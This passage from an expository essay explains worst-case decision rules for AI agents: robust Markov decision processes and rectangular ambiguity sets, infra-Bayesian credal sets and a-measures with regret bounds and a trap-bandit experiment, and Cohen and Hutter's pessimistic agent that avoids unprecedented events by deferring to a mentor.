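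In a rectangular set, the adversary can choose the worst case at one state without limiting its choices at the others, so the problem splits into many small ones. If states share causes, a choice that hurts the agent at one state may help it at another. The adversary then has to compare whole combinations of choices, and thirty yes-or-no causes allow more than a billion of them. Making the set convex doesn't remove this difficulty, because the probabilities of successive steps multiply, and the product can have several local minima.

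Researchers have looked for sets between the two extremes. Shie Mannor and colleagues introduced a model called Lightning Does Not Strike Twice, which Wu and colleagues also analyse. In this model, the probabilities may differ from their estimates at no more than *k* state-action pairs. If the estimate for each leg of the drone's flight is 0.9 and the adversary may lower the probability for only one leg, the worst case is again 0.54. But finding the worst case of a given policy under uncertain transition probabilities is NP-hard in this model too.

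Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, instead build every transition distribution as a mixture, with fixed weights, of a few unknown distributions called factors. The adversary chooses each factor separately, but one factor can affect many states. This problem can be solved efficiently, and in their numerical examples the resulting policy did better than one based on rectangularity by state, both under the estimated probabilities and in empirical tests. The approach is useful only if the designer knows the weights for each transition. Ho and colleagues report that the two kinds of rectangularity are essentially the only structures that allow step-by-step solution for every reward function. A designer who uses neither kind usually needs more knowledge of the problem, more computing time, or both.

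### A worst case that changes at every step

Rectangularity also lets the adversary choose a new distribution each time the agent returns to a state, even if the real probabilities never change. Iyengar calls this the *dynamic* model and contrasts it with a *static* model, in which the adversary chooses only once.

Suppose a pump has two valve settings. One gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A backup pump gives 0.6 per step. The agent has ten steps and doesn't discount. In the static model, the agent can try one setting and switch to the other if the first gives nothing, which guarantees a total of at least 9. In the dynamic model, the settings may swap at any time, so earlier results don't show which one works now. If the agent uses the valve, its best strategy is to choose a setting by coin toss at every step, for an expected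 total of 5. It therefore uses the backup pump throughout, for a total of 6.

Choosing the worst case again at every step makes the agent more conservative because the agent no longer gains anything by learning. Iyengar proves that the two models give the same value to any policy that applies one fixed rule at every step and ignores the past, so the difference matters only to an agent that could learn. The difference doesn't affect the machine example, where no policy beats maintenance if *p* is fixed at 0.8.

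The dynamic model is more reasonable when the world can change before the agent returns to the same state. Iyengar considers it suitable for routing cars, since traffic may well have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction. It is less suitable for routing data packets, which return to the same node so quickly that the delays may not have changed.

### Reversed plans and unwanted information

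Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about free information concerned decisions in several stages. Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, shows how the difficulty arises. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider turned this urn into a two-stage problem, which Iyengar retells with different colours. Someone draws a ball and at first discloses only whether it is yellow. The agent must then choose between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow, each paying 100 dollars if it wins.

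Before the draw, the agent values black-or-yellow at 66.7 dollars and red-or-yellow at 33.3, so it plans to take black-or-yellow. It then learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. If the urn holds *B* black balls, the probability of red is now 30/(30 + *B*), which lies between one third and one, and the probability of black is *B*/(30 + *B*), which lies between zero and two thirds. The red-or-yellow bet is still worth 33.3 dollars, but the black-or-yellow bet is now worth 0, so the agent abandons its plan and takes red-or-yellow.

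If the ball is yellow, both bets win. An agent that foresees its own switch therefore knows that hearing the news amounts to taking red-or-yellow, which is worth 33.3 dollars beforehand. Committing to black-or-yellow without hearing the news is worth 66.7 dollars, so the agent would refuse the free information and even pay up to 33.3 dollars to avoid it. An agent with a single probability distribution has no such reason to avoid the news, because its preferences afterward always agree with its earlier plan.

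Epstein and Schneider's remedy, *recursive multiple priors*, enlarges the set until it is rectangular over time, meaning that it contains every combination of first-stage probabilities from one distribution with second-stage probabilities from another. For example, the enlarged set includes a distribution under which the ball is certain to be red. It takes the zero chance of yellow from an urn with 60 black balls, and the chance of red if the ball isn't yellow, which is one, from an urn with no black balls.

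| Bet | Before the news | After hearing "not yellow" | Before the news, with the enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black or yellow | 66.7 | 0 | 0 |

With the enlarged set, the agent plans to take red-or-yellow from the start, keeps to that plan, and has no reason to avoid the news. But the probability of red now ranges from one ninth to one, although the agent knows that a third of the balls are red. Iyengar calls such a prior "very counterintuitive". The agent would pay nothing for a bet that wins on the 60 balls that aren't red, even though it knows the chance of winning is two thirds.

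The value lost by making the set rectangular depends on what the first stage reveals. If it revealed whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular, and the bet on black or yellow would keep its value of 66.7 dollars. Iyengar thinks the rectangularity assumption is often appropriate over a limited number of steps, because the sources of ambiguity in different periods are typically independent. The assumption fits the urn poorly because a single unknown mixture governs both stages.

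Rectangularity lets the agent solve its problem one step at a time. Shapiro (2014) defines rectangularity by this property and relates it to consistency over time. A designer could instead make the agent choose a complete policy at the start and follow it whatever it hears. This avoids the reversal without adding strange distributions, but the agent then has to compare whole policies against a set that may not be rectangular, which is the computationally hard case. Infra-Bayesian reasoning changes how the agent updates, so that it still takes account of what it would have earned had the news been different.

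### Building the set from data

Iyengar builds the sets from records of what happened after each action. Suppose the agent has taken action *a* in state *s* a total of *n* times, and $\hat p$ gives the observed share of each next state. The set contains every distribution close enough to those shares:

$$\mathcal{P}(s,a)=\Bigl\{p:\ D(p\,\|\,\hat p)\le \frac{c}{2n}\Bigr\}.$$

*D* is relative entropy, and *c* comes from the chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of possible next states minus one. If *n* is large, choosing *c* at the 95 percent level gives a set that contains the true distribution about 95 percent of the time.

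For the machine there are two possible next states and *c* is 3.84. If the machine kept working in 90 of 100 trials, *p* may lie between about 0.84 and 0.95, and running it is worth about 4.0 in the worst case, so the agent maintains it. With 900 successes in 1,000 trials, the range narrows to 0.88–0.92 and the worst case rises to 4.8, which is still too low for the agent to run the machine. If the success rate stays at 90 percent, the agent needs about 2,900 trials before it prefers to run the machine. More data of the same kind would therefore remove its caution.

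The inner minimum looks expensive, since the set contains infinitely many distributions, but for these sets it reduces to a search over a single number η:

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_p[v]=\max_{\eta\ge 0}\Bigl\{-\eta\,\frac{c}{2n}-\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\bigl[e^{-v/\eta}\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

where *v* is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The exponential is the one that appeared with Hansen and Sargent's penalty, and η plays the part of their θ. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, concluded that robustness comes at practically no extra computing cost. Iyengar's own timings, with unoptimised code and a simpler approximation to these sets, were less favourable. Robust value iteration took about twice as long as the ordinary kind with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000.

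Iyengar also compared the rewards of robust and ordinary policies in three randomly generated problems, in which an agent watched a changing process and decided when to stop it. If the estimated probabilities were correct, the robust policy for the 95 percent sets earned about 15 percent less than the ordinary one. In the worst case within those sets, it earned more than two and a half times as much. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differed at only a few critical states. The worst-case comparison favors the robust policy, because that policy was optimized for the same sets. It shows how badly the ordinary policy can do when the estimates are wrong, but not how often conditions come close to the worst case.

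A 95 percent confidence set for each state-action pair doesn't give 95 percent confidence in the whole model. With 500 states and ten actions there are 5,000 pairs, and on average 250 of the sets would exclude the true values. Wiesemann and colleagues instead build one confidence region for all the unknown parameters, so that with probability 1 − β the policy does at least as well as the worst case computed for it.

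Simpler sets can make the agent more cautious than the data justify. In *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023) use sets of all models within a fixed distance of the estimate. They admit that these sets may include absurd models, because in practice the sets generally allow negative probabilities. If the estimated probability of reaching the best next state is 0.02 and the adversary may subtract 0.05, the agent prepares for a probability of −0.03.

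Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping proper probabilities and giving the adversary a budget at each state. The total deviation across all actions at that state, measured by relative entropy or another distance, cannot exceed κ, so an adversary that makes one action look worse has less left for the others. Such sets are rectangular by state, which they say typically improves performance when the data come from estimation. In their 2026 experiments, the new algorithms were several orders of magnitude faster than the best commercial solvers and often only a logarithmic factor slower than methods for ordinary processes.

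These speeds hold for a given discount factor. Value iteration needs about a hundred times as many rounds at a discount factor of 0.999 as at 0.9, which matters for agents that plan far ahead. Ho and colleagues still describe a polynomial-time guarantee for robust processes as unproven. Suilen (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, explains why a proof may be hard to find. A polynomial-time algorithm for the threshold problem (deciding whether the worst-case value reaches a given number) would also settle the long-open question of whether such an algorithm exists for parity games. These are games on graphs that computer scientists use to verify software.

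Faster algorithms don't solve the problem of collecting the data. Cohen and Hutter (2020) object in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that work on robust processes assumes approximate knowledge of the transition probabilities everywhere. To get that knowledge, an agent must explore and observe every failure state that the robust policy is supposed to avoid. The machine's 2,900 trials, for instance, would include about 290 breakdowns. That may be acceptable for a cheap machine or in a simulator, but not for a regional power grid.

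The objection applies to tight sets. If the agent has never tried an action, *n* is zero, the bound is infinite and the set contains every distribution over the listed states. The agent then scores the action as if it led straight to the worst of those states, so it will usually prefer an action it knows better. But a failure that the designer didn't think to list has zero probability under every model in the set, so taking the minimum can't protect the agent against it.

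## Infra-Bayesian reasoning: worst-case choice about what cannot be modelled

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel think no list of possible failures can be complete, because an agent is always smaller than the world it acts in. In 2020 they began publishing work on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and choice for agents that can describe only parts of their world. The theory keeps the worst-case rule but applies it only to what each description leaves unspecified.

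### Why the true model is missing

A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, here a probability for each of its models, and shifts probability towards the models that best predict what it observes. Proofs that this works usually assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's models and has a prior probability above zero. Under that assumption, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins shows that the agent's predictions of what it will observe under the policy it follows converge to the true probabilities.

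Without realizability, the result depends on how the truth differs from the models. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed bias and initially considers every bias equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, it gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next toss. If the coin in fact alternates between heads and tails, this probability settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is a fair approximation. If the coin instead gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the error persists however much data the agent sees. At the end of every run of heads, the agent gives heads a probability of exactly two thirds, but the next run is all tails and longer than all the earlier tosses together.

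One argument against realizability is that agents have limited computing power. An agent has to calculate with each of its models, so each model must be simpler than the agent, but the real world contains the agent and other systems at least as complex. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy adds that nobody can give an agent a reliable prediction of its own behaviour, since the agent might hear the prediction and do the opposite. Two agents that try to predict each other have a similar problem, because each agent's perfect model of the other would have to include a perfect model of itself.

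A reader of Gelb's essay doubted that learning requires a model the agent can run. The reader's example is an unknown function that takes a network of points and returns the size of either the largest group in which all points are linked or the largest group in which none are. Both sizes are very hard to compute for large networks, but a learner can tell which one the function returns by submitting a network in which every point is linked to every other. The answer is the total number of points in the first case and one in the second. The reply published under the essay accepts the example but calls such cases contrived. That seems fair, because the learner starts with only two candidates and knows that one is right, whereas nobody could write a short list of candidates that includes an exact description of the universe.

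### Descriptions with gaps

Kosoy's simplest example is a world made of an endless sequence of binary digits. An agent may notice that every second digit is zero and find no pattern in the rest. It can express what it knows as the set of all probability distributions under which every second digit is certain to be zero. Some of these distributions make the other digits random, and others make them follow rules that no computer could calculate.

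Such a set is called a *credal set* if it is closed and convex. The name comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, and the set *C* in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem is a credal set. In infra-Bayesianism, a *hypothesis* consists of one credal set, or one for each policy. A hypothesis is true if the real distribution lies in the set, so several hypotheses can be true at once.

An ordinary Bayesian could average over all the distributions in the set, which gives a single distribution with definite odds for every digit. The agent must be able to compute this distribution. Kosoy objects that this commits the agent to the false claim that the whole world is simple enough to compute.

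*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the more practical example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good model of the robot's own movements and the objects it handles. The people around it are much harder to predict and may react to what it did earlier, so the robot represents their behaviour only with a set of distributions.

Gelb shows what an agent can gain from leaving a gap in its model. A predictor called Omega has two yes-no questions, and the answer to each is "yes" with probability one half. Omega asks one of them, and the player may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong, or decline to bet. Omega can foresee how the player would answer each question, and if the player would get either wrong, Omega asks one that the player would get wrong.

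Bob, a Bayesian, holds a single distribution over the answers and Omega's choice. Whatever that distribution is, one of the two answers to the question he hears has a probability of at least one half, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents and bets. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so his true expected payoff is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents. Ingrid's credal set gives each answer even odds but leaves Omega's choice open. Any fixed plan to bet has a negative expected payoff in the worst case, and declining is worth zero under every distribution, so she declines.

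Ingrid declines to bet only because Omega can predict her answers. If she could pick them by tossing a coin that Omega can't predict, she would be right half the time whichever question came up. Betting would then be worth 5 cents under every distribution in her set, and she would bet under the same rule.

### Updating without forgetting the other branches

Credal sets are enough for an agent that chooses a complete policy at the start, but not for one that updates as it goes. For example, with Ellsberg's three-colour urn, an agent that updated every distribution by Bayes' rule switched from its planned bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow.

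Updating each distribution separately loses two kinds of information. A distribution that gave the observation a probability of 0.5 is afterwards treated the same as one that gave it 0.01. The update also discards what the agent's policy would have achieved if the observation had been different, although the policy may have been chosen to balance good results in one case against bad results in another.

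Kosoy and Appel keep both facts by replacing each distribution with an *a-measure*, short for affine measure. This is a probability distribution μ multiplied by a weight λ, together with a constant *b*. Neither λ nor *b* may be negative in the version described here. If *f* gives the payoff in each possible history, the a-measure assigns it the value

$$a(f)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b.$$

At the start, λ is 1 and *b* is 0. Now the agent makes an observation. Let *L* equal 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others, and let *g* be what the agent's policy would have earned in those other histories. The update is

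$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \longmapsto\ \bigl(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\bigr).$$

The new measure keeps only the histories that fit what the agent observed, without rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. The update adds the expected payoff from the other histories to the constant. In Ellsberg's urn, both bets pay 100 dollars if the ball is yellow, so the constant is 100 dollars times the probability of yellow. The table shows the result for three of the possible mixtures after the agent hears "not yellow".

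| Black balls in the urn | Measure left on red | Measure left on black | Constant | Value of red or yellow | Value of black or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 66.7 | 100 | 66.7 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

The lowest values are still 33.3 and 66.7, as before the news, so the agent keeps its plan and has no reason to avoid the information. The bet on black or yellow keeps its full value, unlike under Epstein and Schneider's remedy, because the agent never adds a distribution that contradicts what it knows about the urn.

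The same thing happens in general because the new value of any continuation *f* is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[Lf]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)g]+b=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[Lf+(1-L)g]+b.$$

The right-hand side is the value, before the observation, of a policy that earns *f* if the observation occurs and *g* if it doesn't. The agent therefore takes the minimum over the same numbers before and after the observation, so it ranks its options in the same order. Finally, the procedure shifts and rescales all the values so that a sure payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1, which doesn't affect the ranking. If the set contains only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

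An *infradistribution* is a set of a-measures that meets certain technical conditions, such as being closed and convex. Its *lower expectation* of a payoff function is the lowest value that any a-measure in the set assigns to it:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f]=\inf_{a\in\Psi}a(f).$$

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof, every plane passes through the origin and has a total weight of 1. An infradistribution relaxes both requirements, since *b* can lift a plane off the origin and λ can change its total weight. The lower envelope of the planes is still concave, so the agent still favours hedging. A credal set is the special case in which every plane has λ = 1 and *b* = 0.

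The drawback of this consistency is that the agent's choice now depends on payoffs for outcomes that can no longer happen. If both bets had paid nothing on yellow, all the constants in the table would be zero, the lowest values would be 33.3 for the bet on red and 0 for the bet on black, and the agent would choose red. Its choice would change even though the ball, the news and the payoffs still available are the same in both cases.

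Economists have explored the opposite trade-off. *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2018) proposes a rule for updating under ambiguity that counts only payoffs that are still possible. The agent's preferences don't change over time, but it may care about when it receives information. Siniscalchi's analysis of the sure-thing principle suggests that some drawback of this kind is to be expected. For an AI system, keeping to the plan seems the better choice, since a designer who has checked a policy in advance wants the system to carry it out. But the designer must then fix the utility function before the first update, because the constants depend on it.

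### A prior above, a minimum below

So far the agent has had one hypothesis. An infra-Bayesian agent usually has many, and it gives each one a prior probability ζ, as a Bayesian does with models. It takes the minimum only inside each hypothesis and then averages the results:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_i \zeta_i\ \min_{m\in M_i}\mathbb{E}_{m,\pi}[U].$$

The two layers can also be combined into a single ambiguity set, which contains every average, with weights ζ, of one model from each hypothesis. The rule is therefore still maxmin expected utility. Using two layers makes it possible to include a very bad possibility without letting it determine the whole decision.

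Suppose a solar storm might strike the power grid, and the agent can either supply power as usual or cut most of the supply as a precaution. The table compares two ways of representing the storm.

| Action | Utility without a storm | Utility in a storm | Two hypotheses, with a 5% weight on the storm | One hypothesis containing both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply power as usual | 100 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
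| Cut most of the supply | 60 | 5 | 57.25 | 5 |

If the storm and ordinary conditions are separate hypotheses, the agent supplies power as usual and would cut the supply only if the storm had a weight above eight ninths. If one hypothesis includes both, the storm is always the worst case, so the agent cuts the supply, giving up 40 units of utility in ordinary conditions to save 5 in a storm.

If the storm destroyed everything whatever the agent did, the entries in the storm column would be equal. A hypothesis whose minimum is some constant *c* under every policy adds ζ*c* to every score, so it can't change which score is highest. The agent then acts as if it had ruled that hypothesis out, however likely it is. The same is true of a hypothesis in which everything turns out well whatever the agent does. Some critics expect the agent to burn energy so that an imagined adversary can't use it.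 That would require a hypothesis in which burning energy improves the worst case, and such a hypothesis can change which policy scores highest.

The upper layer seems to need trustworthy probabilities, which the agent was supposed to lack. One defence is that ζ can set how much doing badly counts when a hypothesis holds, rather than how likely that hypothesis is to be the whole truth. Complicated hypotheses then get less weight because they take longer to learn. This is a reasonable way to build a learner, but in the storm example the weight determines whether the lights stay on, and if the agent has no experience of storms, the designer sets the weight.

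### Two coins

The prior is also why an agent that plans for the worst case can learn. Suppose an agent guesses 1,000 coin tosses and scores a point for each correct guess. One coin has a fixed but unknown bias. An adversary that knows the agent's policy and all earlier tosses can choose a new bias for the other coin at every toss.

| Policy | Fixed coin, 80% heads | Fixed coin, 50% heads | Coin re-biased at every toss, worst case |
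|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Guess the commoner result so far | about 799 | 500 | 0 |

With the re-biased coin, past tosses don't help predict the next one, and an agent that follows any predictable pattern can be wrong every time. No strategy guarantees more than 500 points. With the fixed coin, an agent that counts heads and tails soon does almost as well as one that knew the bias. The two coins resemble Iyengar's dynamic and static models, but here the same agent can hold both as hypotheses.

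The worst-case rule alone gives the agent no reason to count. If a single hypothesis contains every fixed bias, the worst bias is one half, where counting and random guessing both score 500, so the agent is indifferent. The agent prefers counting if each bias is a separate hypothesis with its own weight, because counting then earns more on average. An agent that also has a hypothesis for the re-biased coin can protect itself by following the pattern at first and returning to random guesses if it keeps losing.

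### What the regret bounds guarantee

Learning theorists measure an agent's success by its *regret*, the difference between the reward it could have earned with full knowledge and the reward it did earn. Their simplest test is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several "arms" and receives a reward. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round goes to zero.

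"Full knowledge" needs a new meaning when the hypotheses have gaps. Appel and Kosoy compare the agent with the worst-case value of a true hypothesis *M*. Write $f^M(a)$ for the lowest expected reward of action *a* that *M* allows. The regret over *T* rounds is

$$\max_{\theta\ \text{consistent with}\ M}\Bigl(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Bigr]\Bigr),$$

where θ is the actual environment and $r_t$ is the reward in round *t*. The environment may react to everything the agent has done, as long as it stays within *M*. If several hypotheses are true, low regret on all of them means that the agent earns on average about as much as the most favourable one guarantees, or more. An agent in a friendly world can thus profit from any regularity that one of its hypotheses captures.

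This standard is more modest than the usual one in adversarial learning, which is the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier theorem that justifies the modesty. It shows that in some robust Markov decision processes, regret by the usual standard must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

Kosoy proved the first of these bounds in 2024 for bandits in which each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set. In each round, an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set. The upper bounds cover certain classes of hypotheses with a linear structure, and lower bounds for special cases show that some of the difficulty is unavoidable. Appel and Kosoy (2025) extended the theory to a much wider range of decision problems. For linear bandits, their regret bound still grows roughly as the square root of *T*, but is proportional to the dimension *Z* of the class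 of hypotheses rather than to *Z*², as in the 2024 bound.

They also treat robust Markov decision processes with *T* episodes of *H* steps each, *S* states and *A* actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound is $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, compared with $H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3}$ in earlier work. It is lower once *T* exceeds about $S^7A/H^6$. With ten states, five actions and ten steps, that threshold is 50 episodes, but with a hundred states it is 500 million. Their algorithm is also not computationally efficient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) relates the bandit problem to smoothed online learning, where efficient methods exist if the learner has a good optimisation routine. But in that setting the learner knows the adversary's credal set in advance, while a robust bandit learner has to discover it.

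None of these bounds implies that the agent is careful while it learns. Kosoy's 2024 algorithm builds on *upper confidence bound*, a deliberately optimistic method. The ordinary version adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and picks the arm with the highest total. With rewards between −1 and 1 and 1,000 rounds to play, the bonus is 1.66 for an arm tried ten times and 0.53 for one tried a hundred times, so the agent favours arms it has tried less often. The infra-Bayesian version is still optimistic about which hypothesis is true, though it assumes the worst about whatever that hypothesis leaves open.

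An agent can tolerate such experiments in these settings because no mistake has lasting effects. Appel and Kosoy keep rewards between 0 and 1, so a bad round loses at most 1 unit of reward, and in the step-by-step problems each episode starts afresh. An agent in charge of a real power grid could not start afresh after destroying it.

### The trap bandit

The theory had rarely been implemented before Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent in a workshop paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many a-measures, but only those at its corners are needed to find the minimum. The update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners, and the program can store and update a short list of the a-measures at the corners. Given a single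 a-measure, the program behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

Their main test of caution is a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm sometimes gives −1,000 instead. The infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over which arm is better, but it puts safe and risky worlds in one set without assigning them probabilities. The Bayesian agents give the risky world a probability. The table shows the infra-Bayesian agent and the *greedy* Bayesian, which always picks the arm with the highest expected reward.

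| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a good prior. The agent with the wrong prior kept pulling the better arm because its prior gave a trap a low probability. A Bayesian agent that chose arms by Thompson sampling, which adds some random exploration, did almost as badly with the same prior. Its catastrophe rate was 0.645.

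In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret. Each pull of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to regret on average, so the median regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 wrong pulls, which is consistent with runs of 100 pulls. The agent first works out which arm gives the higher average reward. Under the risky model, that arm has the trap, so the agent avoids it. In a safe world, it therefore chooses the worse arm almost every time. It also gets hardly any evidence that the trap is missing, because only the arm it avoids could provide that evidence.

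Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common traps are. If we treat the medians as rough averages, the infra-Bayesian agent does better than the Bayesian agent that expects 1 percent of worlds to be risky once the actual share exceeds about 6 percent. A designer who could estimate that share reliably would do better to use a Bayesian agent with the estimate as its prior. The experiment therefore supports the worst-case rule when a catastrophe would be very harmful and nobody knows even roughly how likely it is.

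In another test by Aryal and colleagues, an unknown mechanism reset each arm's chance of reward at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and it doesn't switch even if the first arm keeps giving more reward. The classical agents did worse in their worst cases, but each had a prior that put all its weight on one corner of the allowed range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

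The program also solved Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing 1 dollar. The agent left the open box behind whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which is the best policy. But the agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

All these tasks are *stateless*, meaning that a pull doesn't change which actions are available next or what rewards they give, though the agent may learn from it. The agent can't save resources, build anything, acquire protection or lock anyone out. The trap bandit can therefore show an agent avoiding a dangerous arm, but not whether it would gather resources if it could. Aryal and colleagues leave planning over several steps to future work.

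## Restraint: an agent that avoids causing what has never happened before

In the trap bandit, the designers knew about the trap and wrote it into the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter wanted an agent that also avoids failures nobody has thought of. The agent in their 2020 paper plans over an unlimited future, in a world that never resets, and maximises its worst-case expected reward. They prove that if it is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause an event that hasn't happened before, even if its designers can't describe the event. This is the strongest formal argument that the worst-case rule leads to restraint.

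### How the agent chooses

The agent starts with a prior over a countable set of models and updates it by Bayes' rule. A model may let the next observation depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent need never see the same situation twice. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent rescales the discounted total to the same range. At every step it goes through the following procedure:

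1. It ranks its models by their current probability and keeps them from the top down until their combined probability exceeds a number β. These models are its ambiguity set.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set, considering only *deterministic* policies, which never choose by chance. Cohen and Hutter call this highest value the pessimistic value.
3. It either takes that policy's next action or lets the mentor choose one.

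Suppose five models have probabilities of 60, 25, 10, 4 and 1 percent. If β is 0.9, the set contains the top three models, and if β is 0.98, it contains the top four. A model's probability determines only whether it is in the set, not how much weight it has there.

To decide whether to hand a step to the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor's policy at random from its current beliefs. It calculates the reward it would expect if that mentor took over in that world, and hands over the step if this expected reward exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin. For example, if the expected reward is 0.7, the pessimistic value is 0.4 and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent has a 15 percent chance of handing over. It also hands over whenever the pessimistic value is exactly zero, which Cohen and Hutter call the *zero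 condition*. These handovers let the mentor do the exploring that pessimism discourages the agent from doing.

### A twin for every event

An *event* here is a set of histories that each end in an action, such as "the agent opens every circuit breaker at once" or "the agent takes an action that will probably flood the control room". Let μ be the true model and *E* an event that hasn't happened yet. The proof uses a twin of μ that agrees with it about everything until *E* happens, after which the reward is zero forever.

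1. The twin is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory. A program for the twin runs the program for μ and checks at each step whether *E* has happened, so it stays within the limits if the check is cheap enough.
2. Let *w* be the prior probability of μ and *cw* that of the twin. Until *E* happens, both make the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them. The twin's probability stays at *c* times that of μ.
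3. The probability of μ is unlikely ever to fall far. If μ is true, the expected value of 1 divided by this probability never rises, so it behaves like a share price from which nobody can expect to profit. If the price had more than a 1/*k* chance of ever reaching *k* times its starting value, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that point and expect a profit. The chance that the probability of μ ever falls to *w*/*k* is therefore at most 1/*k*.
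4. If the twin's probability is above 1 − β, the twin is in the ambiguity set, because all the other models together have a probability below β.
5. With the twin in the set, any deterministic policy whose next action causes *E* has a worst-case value of zero. If another policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers that one. If none does, the zero condition holds and the mentor chooses.

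The agent can therefore be the first to cause *E* only if the probability of μ falls to (1 − β)/*c* or lower. Step 3 limits the chance of that, which gives

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ first})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

### How pessimistic the agent must be

The table shows how large β must be for a 99 percent guarantee.

| Prior probability of the true model, *w* | Relative weight of the twin, *c* | Largest allowed 1 − β |
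|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 0.01 | 0.000000001 | 0.0000000000001 |

In the first row, β is 0.9999999. The bound is above zero only if β exceeds 0.99999. With a β of 0.99, which sounds cautious, the formula gives 1 − 1,000, so it guarantees nothing.

The second row shows the benefit of a long period in which the mentor takes every action. Cohen and Hutter suggest this because the agent's beliefs afterward can serve as a new prior, with much more weight on the true model. The third row is for an event that is harder to describe. Under a common kind of prior, each extra bit in a model's shortest program halves its weight, so a *c* of 0.001 allows about ten extra bits and a *c* of one billionth about thirty. An event such as "the operators can no longer regain control of the grid" would probably need far more bits.

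To protect against an event, the designers don't have to describe it, but they do have to guess how complicated it is in order to choose β. A single β protects against all events above a given *c*, since step 3 concerns only the true model. These include harmless and useful events, such as the first use of a better repair method. That event has a twin too, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will leave it to the mentor.

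### Keeping up with the mentor

An agent that always asked for help would be safe but useless. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, their agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and that its probability of asking for help goes to zero. Roughly, the models in the set come to predict correctly the results of whatever the agent keeps doing. If the mentor's policy still looked better, the agent would keep handing control to the mentor, learn what that policy achieves, and then match it.

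These results give no rate at which the requests fade. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives one for a related agent, which averages over its models instead of taking a minimum, and yields to the mentor when even its best policy has an expected value of −1 or less. These safety requests take up only a constant number of steps. The mentor also explores for an expected number of steps of order $T^{2/3}\log T$ in the first *T* steps. Ignoring constants, that is about 14 percent of the first million steps and 2 percent of the first billion.

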